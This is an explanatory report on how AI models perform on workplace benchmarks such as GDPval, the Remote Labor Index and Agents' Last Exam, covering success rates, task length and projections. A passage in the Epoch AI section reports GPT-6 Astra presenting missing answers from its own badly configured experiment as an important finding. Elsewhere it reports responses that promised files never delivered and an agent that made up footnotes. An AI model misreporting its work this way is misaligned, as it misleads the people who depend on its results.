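The table gives the results for eight of the 22 families. Success again means a score of at least 7. The slope is the fall in the log-odds of success for each tenfold increase in human time, so a negative slope means that models did slightly better on longer tasks. Brackets give the standard error, a measure of sampling noise. If a slope is smaller in size than about twice its standard error, the true slope could easily be zero.

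| Job family | Success rate | Slope per tenfold increase | Mean human time (hours) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | −0.07 (0.20) | 10.1 | 600 |
| Computer and Mathematical | 55.6% | 0.29 (0.06) | 20.2 | 5,755 |
| Business and Financial Operations | 55.6% | 0.18 (0.06) | 13.7 | 5,925 |
| Management | 56.0% | 0.28 (0.06) | 16.8 | 6,510 |
| Office and Administrative Support | 63.9% | 0.14 (0.07) | 3.2 | 5,680 |
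| Healthcare Practitioners and Technical | 64.9% | 0.06 (0.07) | 3.8 | 5,235 |
| Personal Care and Service | 65.5% | 0.39 (0.11) | 2.9 | 1,770 |
| Installation, Maintenance, and Repair | 69.0% | −0.06 (0.19) | 5.1 | 920 |

Models had success rates between 54.8% and 69.0% in every job family except Legal. Installation and repair had the highest rate, partly because the survey left out its physical work.

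Computing's place near the bottom is more surprising, because AI companies have put great effort into programming. One reason may be that much of the work in this family is not programming. In one instance, a network administrator has to plan a training session for 25 staff who are switching to a new login system. Where the work is programming, a model that has to answer in 700 words, without running any code, can't do what coding agents do.

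Computing tasks also take about six times as long as office support tasks, and at the survey's overall slope that difference alone would lower success by about five percentage points. The slope was flatter when the researchers compared tasks only within the same occupation, which would reduce the effect to about three points. The actual gap between the two families is eight points, so length might account for about half of it. This estimate is rough because a few very long tasks can raise the mean task lengths a lot. Length doesn't explain why legal tasks have a lower success rate than computing tasks, since legal tasks are half as long.

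Success rates may also differ because workers in some fields grade more strictly. Lawyers rated the legal answers and mechanics rated the repair answers, and nobody rated both. If lawyers are stricter about what they would use without edits, legal work will have a lower success rate even when the answers are equally good. That lower rate might correctly indicate whether a law firm would use the output, but it reflects law firms' standards as well as AI performance.

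The slopes also vary by job family. In 11 of the 22 families, success clearly falls as tasks get longer, by 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length, starting from a 60% success rate. In the other 11, the slope is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but length may still matter. Legal has only 600 ratings, from about 120 workers, compared with 6,510 ratings in Management, so a slope as steep as Management's could easily go undetected in Legal. Mertens and colleagues suggest that slopes depend on the extent to which longer tasks consist of steps that build on one another.

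Results for single occupations would be even less reliable. Lyu and Thompson tested the occupation averages in their sample by splitting the ratings into halves and comparing them. On a scale from 0 (the halves have nothing in common) to 1 (perfect agreement), the result was 0.093. Their sample had only about 15 ratings per occupation, and the full survey has several times as many, so its averages should be more reliable. But the survey is still unsuitable for ranking individual occupations, such as paralegals against court clerks. Even job family accounted for only about 3% of the variation in their sample's ratings, and most of the variation was between answers within the same family.

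### Larger models and newer models

Because the survey includes 41 models, the researchers could separate the effect of a model's size from that of its release date. They measured size by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, and counted a model as large if it had more than 100 billion.

Large models outperformed small ones by a wider margin on short tasks than on long ones. In the fitted curves, their lead is about ten percentage points on five-minute tasks but less than six points on 40-hour tasks. With each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human, the log-odds of success fall by 0.32 for large models and 0.23 for small ones.

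Newer models did better on tasks of all lengths. The success rates of models released in 2025 were about eight percentage points higher than those of models from 2023 and 2024 on five-minute tasks, and about nine points higher on 40-hour tasks. Success rates fell with task length at almost the same rate in both groups. Both patterns held when the researchers accounted for size and release date together. The comparison by release date is the best evidence for the rising tide because it compares successive generations of models directly.

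Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine smaller steps, which would explain why size alone helps less. That is plausible, but the survey doesn't test it. The model size groups are also partly guesswork, because companies often don't publish parameter counts. The researchers classed OpenAI's o4-mini as large and GPT-5-mini as small.

### The pace of improvement

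To estimate the pace of improvement, the researchers used only the best models available in each quarter from spring 2024 to summer 2025. These models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% to just over 70%. Across tasks that take people from five minutes to 24 hours, it rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year.

The MIT FutureTech researchers assumed that the log-odds of success rise at a steady rate with release date while the slope stays the same, and they found no significant sign that the slope was changing. The log-odds rose by 0.41 a year, which multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. If a model has a 50% chance of success, or odds of 1, a model released a year later would have odds of 1.5, or a 60% chance. The same gain adds fewer percentage points when the success rate is already high, so a year of progress would raise a 90% chance only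 to about 93%.

Failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length. The survey also gives a doubling time of 2.7 months for the length of task that models can do at a fixed success rate. This looks faster than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months, but the comparison is misleading. With a steady yearly gain and a fixed slope:

doubling time in years = slope per doubling ÷ yearly gain in log-odds

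For the best models the slope was 0.31 per tenfold increase, or about 0.093 per doubling. Dividing this by the yearly gain of 0.41 gives a doubling time of 0.23 years, or 2.7 months. The same yearly gain would give a doubling time of nearly a year and a half if the slope were 0.6 per doubling, the value METR assumed when it had no better data. A flat curve produces a short doubling time even when models are improving slowly. Mertens and colleagues make this point and prefer to measure the pace by the change in success rates.

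The choice of measure also matters at the higher quality standards. The doubling time is 2.4 months for average quality and 1.6 months for superior quality, and the researchers describe progress there as even faster. But failure rates, the measure they prefer, halve more slowly at these standards, taking 2.3 to 3.1 years for average quality and 3.2 to 4.5 years for superior quality.

### The projection for 2030

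If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates by 2030 to range from 88% for the longest tasks in the survey, which take about five days, to 97% for tasks of about six minutes. The projected ranges are 85% to 96% for average quality and 78% to 91% for superior quality.

In spring 2024, the best models succeeded on about 57% of tasks of median length, or odds of about 1.3 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 every year gives about 13 to 1 at the start of 2030, or a success rate of about 93%. Going from 90% to 98% would take another four years, a long time for work where mistakes are dangerous. The researchers estimate, with much more uncertainty, that models might reach near-perfect success at average quality by 2035.

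MIT FutureTech calls the projection an upper bound because it expects progress to slow. Developers have already increased the computing power used in training by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may become too expensive. Improvements in algorithms may be slowing, and chips are approaching physical limits. The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve near 100%, where there is little data, although another S-shaped curve gave similar results.

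However, "upper bound" is too strong because it assumes that progress won't speed up, and METR and Epoch AI have since reported faster progress in programming and mathematics. It is unknown whether progress has also sped up for leases and training plans, but it is plausible.

The newest models in the survey date from August 2025, so its results don't cover models released in 2026. Extending the trend to the end of 2026 gives a forecast success rate of about 81% on 90-minute tasks for the best models. The survey's method is also dated, because each model wrote a single answer without opening files, searching the web or checking its work with other software, while many people now give such jobs to agents that can do all three.

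### What changed between the two versions

Mertens and colleagues released preliminary results in April 2026, when they had less than a third of the current ratings, and dated the revision July 21. Success in this table again means a score of at least 7.

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Raw data discarded | 34.6% | 43.0% |
| Success rate, all models | 60% | 60% |
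| Slope per tenfold increase | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Gain per year | 8–11 points | 7.9–10 points |
| Doubling time | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Projection | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

The new projection is higher mostly because it is for a year later. Subtracting one year of progress gives about 83% to 96% for 2029, close to the original range. The yearly gain also hardly changed, while the doubling time fell by more than a quarter, which again shows that doubling times are unstable when the curve is flat.

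In April the team estimated that the models of spring 2024 had a 50% success rate on three-hour tasks, but the revised curve gives about 58%. The preliminary sample had too much white-collar work and too little blue-collar work, and the larger sample should be more balanced.

The revision changed results the most for the smaller job families. The slope for personal care and service fell from 0.93 to 0.39 per tenfold increase in human time. The success rate for legal work rose from 46.8% to 49.8%, and the rate for installation and repair fell from 72.5%, which was based on only 120 ratings, to 69.0%. Murray's article describes the revised survey but still gives the old figure, "more than 70%", for installation and repair.

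## Comparing AI output with professionals' work: GDPval and later benchmarks

Workers in the MIT FutureTech survey compared AI answers with what they imagined an average colleague would produce. GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in September 2025, uses real professionals' work instead. A professional and a model each attempt the same task, and another professional in that occupation compares the two results without knowing which is which. The model's win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader judges its work to be at least as good as the professional's.

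The argument for this method is that finished work has qualities that a short written answer can't show. A client who pays for a sales presentation wants correct figures, legible slides, a suitable tone and a file that opens. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues let graders weigh all of these in *GDPval*. Direct comparison also reduces the survey's problem of graders being stricter in some fields, because a strict grader is strict with both the professional's version and the model's.

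Patwardhan and colleagues give two more reasons for using this method. It has no fixed ceiling, because researchers can replace the professional's version with a stronger one once models routinely beat it. It may also give early warning, because figures on AI use and economic growth could lag far behind what models can already do. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy.

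### How OpenAI built the tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues started from sectors of the economy, whereas the MIT survey started from O\*NET's full task list. They chose the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), including health care, finance, government and manufacturing. Within each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those that people do mostly on a computer. GPT-4o classified each O\*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, which include lawyers, software developers, nurse practitioners, real estate brokers and audio technicians, earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

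OpenAI then recruited professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, who had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. They wrote the task instances based on their own past work. Each instance consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product. In one request, which appears in the testing firm Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a touring band's audio technician has to make a one-page stage plan. The plan must show the microphones, amplifiers and monitor speakers of five musicians, with the drummer's speaker at about ten o'clock, and include numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

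Experts reviewed each task at least three times, and five times on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, or 30 per occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation. The experts who wrote the public tasks estimated that a professional would need an average of 6.7 hours to complete one, and reviewers checked these estimates.

Grading takes a lot of expert time. For the launch results, each model attempted every public task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI also offers an automated grader, which agrees with experts slightly less often than they agree with one another. The blinding was imperfect because the writing could reveal which model produced it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and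 Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

### What graders preferred in 2025

The best of the seven models at launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. OpenAI described the best models as approaching parity with experts, but parity on this measure is above 50% because ties count. Two equally good professionals who tied on a fifth of their tasks would each win 40% of the time and have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. Readers also have to check which rate a chart uses, since Epoch AI shows outright wins by default for GDPval.

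Results varied a lot by occupation. The strongest models came close to the professionals in government, retail and wholesale work. Transformer reported that graders usually preferred the work of Claude and GPT-5 to that of human software developers, and that Claude matched or beat editors and government grants managers on much of their work. Exact figures are hard to find because OpenAI published the occupation results only as a chart. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, uses that chart to sort nine occupations into bands by the models' win rate, which is at least 50% for lawyers, between 25% and 49% for real estate brokers, and below 25% for nurse practitioners.

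These bands don't fit the MIT FutureTech results, in which legal work had the lowest success rate of any job family and health care was above average. Strict grading by lawyers could explain the mismatch for legal work, but not for nursing. The form of the work may matter more. Models answered ORQA's own questions without looking anything up, and got 82.8% right for nurse practitioners but only 42.2% for lawyers. The ORQA paper suggests that public health guidance helped models with the nursing questions, and that the legal questions required an exact provision, while GDPval rewards a long, well-made document.

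Chance may also explain part of it, because the public set has only five tasks per occupation. If a model would beat the professional on exactly half of everything nurse practitioners do, there would still be a more than one-in-three chance of it winning either at most one or at least four of five randomly chosen tasks. Extra attempts and extra graders don't help with this, because they use the same five tasks. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) calls for additional sampling before anyone treats the public cases as covering an occupation. Even the full set's 30 tasks per occupation depend on who wrote them. Transformer gives the example of recreation workers: a camp director may spend the day on equipment and activities, while someone at a city community centre mostly schedules rooms and does paperwork.

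Results also varied by file type. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every type except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute Claude's lead to better layout and visual design, but caution that the occupations that produce plain text tend to differ from those that produce slides. Newer models still often fall short on spreadsheet work. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested agents on 70 workplace requests that come with complete spreadsheets. The best agent, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met all of the expert's criteria in only 38.3% of attempts.

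### Why models lost

OpenAI used the graders' written reasons to work out why models lost, and the most common cause was a failure to follow instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out a requested file or other deliverable in 7.8% of all samples, and Grok 4 did so in 6.0%. In some of these cases, the response included a promise to provide the file. The figure was below 2% for GPT-5 and Claude. Graders mentioned broken formatting in 5.1% of GPT-5's samples, about twice as often as for Claude. They reported factual errors in only 2% to 3.5% of samples for each of the four models, though a factual error is easier to miss than a missing file.

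Some of the faults were easy to fix. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. A longer prompt eliminated them by telling the model to convert its files to images and inspect them, and to avoid a special hyphen that some computers display badly. With the new prompt, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors also fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. More reasoning effort, meaning more computation before the model answers, raised the win rate by up to six points. A launch score therefore partly measured how well OpenAI had set up the model.

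Work that loses to a professional's can still be useful. OpenAI asked other experts to review the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. They judged a little under half acceptable but weaker than the professional's, about 26% too bad to use, and about another 3% catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In the other 23% of cases, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's version.

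### What the speed and cost claims assume

OpenAI's most striking figures concern speed and cost. GPT-5 completed the public tasks about 90 times faster than the experts and 474 times more cheaply. These ratios ignore quality, and they also ignore the time somebody needs to read the result. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore calculated what happens when an expert asks the model once, reviews the output, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

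expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review the model's output. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as without AI. The last column of the table is for an expert who keeps asking the model until its output is satisfactory.

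| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without review | Try once, then do it by hand | Keep trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The savings in money were slightly larger than the savings in time. Trying GPT-5 once cut the cost of the work by a factor of 1.18, and trying it repeatedly cut the cost by a factor of 1.63. With GPT-4o, the expert would have lost both time and money.

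With these review times, a model has to win about 28% of comparisons before it saves any time. Review also limits the gains from better models. Even if a model never lost, an expert who still spent 109 minutes checking each result would be only about 3.6 times as fast. Quicker checking would then help a great deal, but its safety depends on how bad the remaining errors are.

Some of the assumptions are unfavourable to AI. The expert is assumed to discard every losing draft, although graders found nearly half of GPT-5's losing drafts acceptable. The expert also never gets faster at reviewing or writes a better request after a failure, and is assumed to need no review of their own work. Median wages probably also understate what such experienced people cost.

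Other assumptions favour AI. The formula has no term for the cost of a catastrophic mistake, which could easily outweigh many small savings. The "keep trying" column assumes that every attempt at any task has the same chance of success. If GPT-5 always fails on some GDPval tasks, as it did on some of METR's software tasks, an expert who keeps trying will waste many hours on them. OpenAI calculated all of these figures from averages without observing professionals work this way, so they are scenarios rather than measured productivity gains.

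### The newest scores

The launch scores are now well out of date. Fortune (2025) reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals 70.9% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* put that model at 83.0%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), from April, gives these win-or-tie rates:

| Model | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
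| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

OpenAI's Pro versions cost more and are meant for hard problems, yet they scored slightly lower than the standard versions. Differences of two or three points at this level probably mean little. Some of the remaining losses may also come more from disagreement between graders than from faults in the work.

April's rates appear to be the latest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (July 2026) lists a different measure, computed by Artificial Analysis, and the results tables in its *GPT-6 Astra* (September) include neither measure. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, but a test on which models already win or tie 85% of the time no longer distinguishes new models well.

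Patwardhan and colleagues had argued that harder comparisons are possible. In *Joules-to-GDP*, a study of how much useful work AI does per unit of energy, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) had experts redo the public tasks with AI's help. GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched or beat these assisted experts only about half as often as it did unaided ones. An AI judge made the comparisons, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, comparisons with unaided professionals become less informative as more professionals use AI.

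Artificial Analysis avoids the human baseline altogether. Its version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA, gives models the public tasks along with a command line and a web browser, then compares their outputs with one another in blind pairs. In the first version another AI model picked the winners. The results produce Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated side wins, counting a tie as half a win:

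chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, had 1830. The top 15 entries included no OpenAI models. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting one configuration of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. With a 266-point lead over that configuration, Opus 5.5 would be expected to win about 82% of their comparisons. Its nine-point lead over Muse Wonder Full corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the top three are effectively tied.

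An Elo rating can't be converted into a win-or-tie rate against professionals, because their work isn't part of the comparison. The 82% above is a win rate against a DeepSeek model, so it can't be compared with the 84.9% that GPT-5.5 achieved against people. Ratings from different versions of GDPval-AA aren't comparable either. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1932, but OpenAI's July table has it at about 1760 on version 2. By September, Artificial Analysis had changed how it samples comparisons and reset the scale again. A model's rating may therefore fall even if the model hasn't become worse.

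### Task length and detailed requests

Patwardhan and colleagues grouped GDPval's tasks by human completion time and found that win rates were highest for tasks under two hours and fell steadily for longer ones. They did not fit a success-duration curve or calculate a time horizon. Doing so would be awkward because longer tasks may also give the professional more chances to make mistakes. If the professional's work gets worse on longer tasks, the win rate can stay level even while the model's work gets worse too. METR's automatic checks avoid this problem because they hold the standard fixed.

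The requests are also much more detailed than those most people get at work. They average 337 words, and 43% of the public tasks have no input file, according to *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026). The model has one chance to produce the result and can't ask questions. OpenAI tested the effect of less guidance by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length. The shorter versions left out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it had trouble working out the context.

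The use of one-shot requests probably matters more in some occupations than in others. An editor often receives a text with clear instructions. Transformer noted that models seemed weaker in occupations where people build relationships over time or have to guess what a client really wants. A one-shot request leaves out much of that work.

### How the 2026 benchmarks differ

Several benchmarks from 2026 keep GDPval's realistic files and expert-written tasks but change which work they include or how they grade it. GDPWorks, which Zeinali and colleagues describe in an appendix, covers 36 occupations that GDPval leaves out. Its 83 tasks take people a median of 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval's public tasks, and typically include six input files instead of one. (GDPval's average of 6.7 hours is a mean, which a few very long tasks can raise.) Zeinali and colleagues have not yet reported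 any model's results on GDPWorks.

In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) choose work that people want to hand over, and object to choosing it by economic value. They built 130 tasks in 35 occupations, using a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated their own duties. For example, reporters most want help with checking facts, so JobBench has a reporter check water-quality records across several years, whereas GDPval has one edit a story from a supplied packet of sources. An AI judge gives credit only when the work meets every criterion in a related chain, so a right answer from wrong reasoning gets no credit. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result on the harder half of the tasks, with 45.9% of the available credit.

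DAYJOB, from the data company Surge AI, replaces the long brief with the kind of message a colleague might send. It has 50 health care tasks, which take professionals an estimated 13.6 hours on average, and 80 finance tasks, which take 16.6. The requests average 49 words in health care and 81 in finance, and the agent has to search through about 20 files or more, many of them irrelevant. In one finance task, the agent has to say whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out. Somebody has entered a share price quoted in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million.

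An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, and there are typically around 50. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest pass rates, at 24.7% in health care and 23.9% in finance. These rise to 62.4% and 58.3% if attempts may miss up to a tenth of the criteria. Finley and colleagues reasonably prefer the strict rule because all criteria count equally, so under a looser rule an agent could find the pricing error, recommend sending the reports too early, and still pass.

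Comparing these scores with GPT-5.5's 84.9% doesn't show that models do worse on longer work, because GDPval measures whether a model's work is at least as good as a professional's, while DAYJOB checks that it has none of the faults on a list. Finley and colleagues don't report how often a professional would pass. DAYJOB is also still one-shot, since its instructions tell the agent to finish without asking for clarification. The Remote Labor Index and simulated workplaces go further by testing whole projects, some of which involve other people.

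## Testing whole projects and real workplaces

A self-contained task comes with a clear request and the right files, so somebody has already done part of the job. At work, a manager is more likely to ask for "the usual report." The employee has to find last month's version, work out which of three spreadsheets is current, ask a colleague why the totals disagree, and revise the report when the client doesn't like it. Critics of self-contained tasks argue that models are bad at these steps, and that a high GDPval score therefore overstates how much of an occupation AI can do.

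*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) is a review for Epoch AI of GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents (Mercor's set of banking, consulting and legal tasks). All three are one-shot, so an agent never has to draw out what a client wants or respond to feedback. The tasks also come without a company's policies or strategy, and removing private data may have simplified the files. Brand and Burnham still expect progress on these tests to track how useful AI is. But they think even very high scores would mean that professionals delegate more of the execution and spend more time planning and checking, as many programmers already do.

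Epoch AI's Anson Ho adds that models reached parity with professionals on GDPval while AI's economic effects stayed small. This is weaker evidence, because slow adoption would produce the same pattern even if the scores were accurate.

### Paid freelance projects

One way to make a test more realistic is to use work that somebody bought. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, ran the study jointly. Freelancers received an average of $41 for supplying the brief, the input files and their finished work. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. They took the freelancers an average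 of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and had a median price of $200.

Three reviewers compare an agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects where a majority finds the agent's work acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's.

At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. GPT-5, whose win-or-tie rate on GDPval was about 39%, had a rate of 1.7%. Reviewers found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Agents submitted eight-second videos when eight minutes were required, and pictures that showed a different-looking house from each angle. The few successes were mostly audio and image work, with some report writing and interactive charts.

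The scores hardly rose for months, and in June 2026 HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the best figure had "barely moved." Import AI (2026) then reported a rise to 16.1% in July. The 16.1% figure covered only 218 projects because, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the US government restricted access to the model, Claude Fable 5, before the evaluators had finished. The table gives the later figure from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, with the approximate number of projects out of 240.

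| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Scale Labs gives no margins of error. With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval would be about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and about 1% to 5% for the launch score, so the rise is too large to be due to chance.

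However, some of the gain comes from a better set-up. The first agents had one hour and $30 per project, and little of the relevant software. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newest ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its output costs more. A second agent also criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Still, the set-up does not account for most of the gain.

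Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the launch agents but completed only nine projects. Fable 5 nearly doubled Opus 4.8's score with the same tools, though it had a larger budget.

Fable 5 still fails about five projects in six. In one failed project, the client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's design was much better than earlier models', but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for a jeweller to accept. The standard for each project is a freelancer's version, which passes by definition, so it is unclear how often a second freelancer would match it.

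The index also provides less evidence about how agents handle missing context than its realism suggests. Each brief comes with everything the agent needs, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with clients, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. The low scores do show that agents struggle with long, fiddly projects in video, 3D modelling and design.

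### An exam across 55 fields

The Remote Labor Index covers few office occupations. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is meant to cover nearly all digital work. The team, led from the University of California, Berkeley, grouped O\*NET occupations that use similar software into 55 fields and left out those whose core work isn't digital. By the team's own mapping, GDPval covers 16 of these fields and the Remote Labor Index covers 14. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, Yiyou Sun says the exam was a response to predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027.

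More than 250 experts contributed to the exam, and many submitted past projects that had taken days or weeks. It has 1,490 task instances, about 150 of them public. In most cases, a script compares the agent's files with an expert's. The script often begins with a pass-or-fail condition. For example, if an agent's instructions for a machine tool would cause a collision, the agent scores zero even if the rest of its work is accurate.

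This kind of scoring limits what the exam can include. Sun and colleagues reject the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody could check the result objectively, but they accept recreating a particular game in a particular program. The exam therefore doesn't test deciding what a game should be like, which is a large part of a designer's job.

In the June 2026 paper, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did best, earning full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. Fable 5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, earned full marks on 22.0%. The table shows GPT-5.5's results by difficulty tier. A few tasks belong to two tiers.

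| Tier | Tasks | Full marks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

The average pass rate on the hardest tier was below 1% across all the main set-ups, and no agent passed more than one of its 38 tasks. The team deliberately put the hardest work in that tier, while the middle tier has at least one task from every field, so the middle tier's 22.7% pass rate is a better guide to digital work in general.

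Average scores, which include partial credit, also varied by field. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 scored roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, 50% to 55% in business and legal work, and under 25% in education. These figures come from about a dozen public tasks per group of fields, so the ranking could easily change with a different sample.

Sun and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the Claude Opus 4.7 failures they examined came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attribute to a lack of specialist knowledge. Agents often wrote their own scripts when a professional would have used the proper design or engineering software. This is a serious weakness, but it differs from missing context because the agents had the files and lacked knowledge of the trade.

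In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had set a new record on the exam, surpassing the June scores.

### Adding the mess of an office

Some researchers include the messiness of real work in their tests. APEX-Agents puts its 480 tasks in file systems full of duplicates and half-finished projects for other clients. In February 2026 the best model scored 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval, even though the APEX tasks take experts about two hours and GDPval's take about seven. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the messy files. Brand and Burnham note that the task writers also used language models to make the tasks harder, and the two tests are graded differently.

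Other simulations add different obstacles. *ShellBench* (2026) describes AutomationBench, which has 600 public business workflows across 47 simulated applications. The agent has to follow company rules and deal with misleading records. Workspace-Bench includes several old versions of some files. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes ClawMark, a test in which a job lasts several simulated days and the data changes between the agent's turns. The *Continual Learning Exam* itself links assignments so that an agent can use what it learned from earlier ones, as an employee would. All of these are more like office work than a single brief is, but their obstacles are still invented and may be easier or harder than real ones.

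### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI avoided that problem by testing models on its staff's work. In February 2026, Ho tried to get agents to do three tasks, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. An agent succeeded if it produced something Ho would use.

The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the real model's. The second was to write a newsletter article from supplied data. Claude Opus 4.5 got about forty comments over two rounds of feedback, but Ho still preferred to start from scratch. The third was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two hours. OpenAI's browser agent copied the main text to one of them but made up the footnotes.

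All three attempts failed. Ho gave each task a 5% or 10% chance of being solved by the end of 2026, and expected the chance to reach 50% only between late 2027 and early 2029. Ho didn't expect to lose the job at that point, because people can move on to whatever AI still does badly.

Epoch's second attempt was larger. Six models each tried 11 tasks once, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best performers were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, whose work met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's.

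The zero in February and the 65% in October measure different things. In February Ho asked whether the work was usable, and in October the researchers counted how many criteria it met. The October result was also zero by February's standard, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. More than a third of the effort may remain, because the models may have met the easier criteria first.

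One failure shows why the remaining criteria matter. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their word limits so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities, and a reader who saw only the write-up might well have believed it.

Epoch's results also have a selection effect. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This makes sense for tracking the remaining work, but models will keep failing a test that drops tasks once they can do them. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including those two, met the employee standard.

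### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has much more data of this kind, because its researchers hand work to agents every day. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

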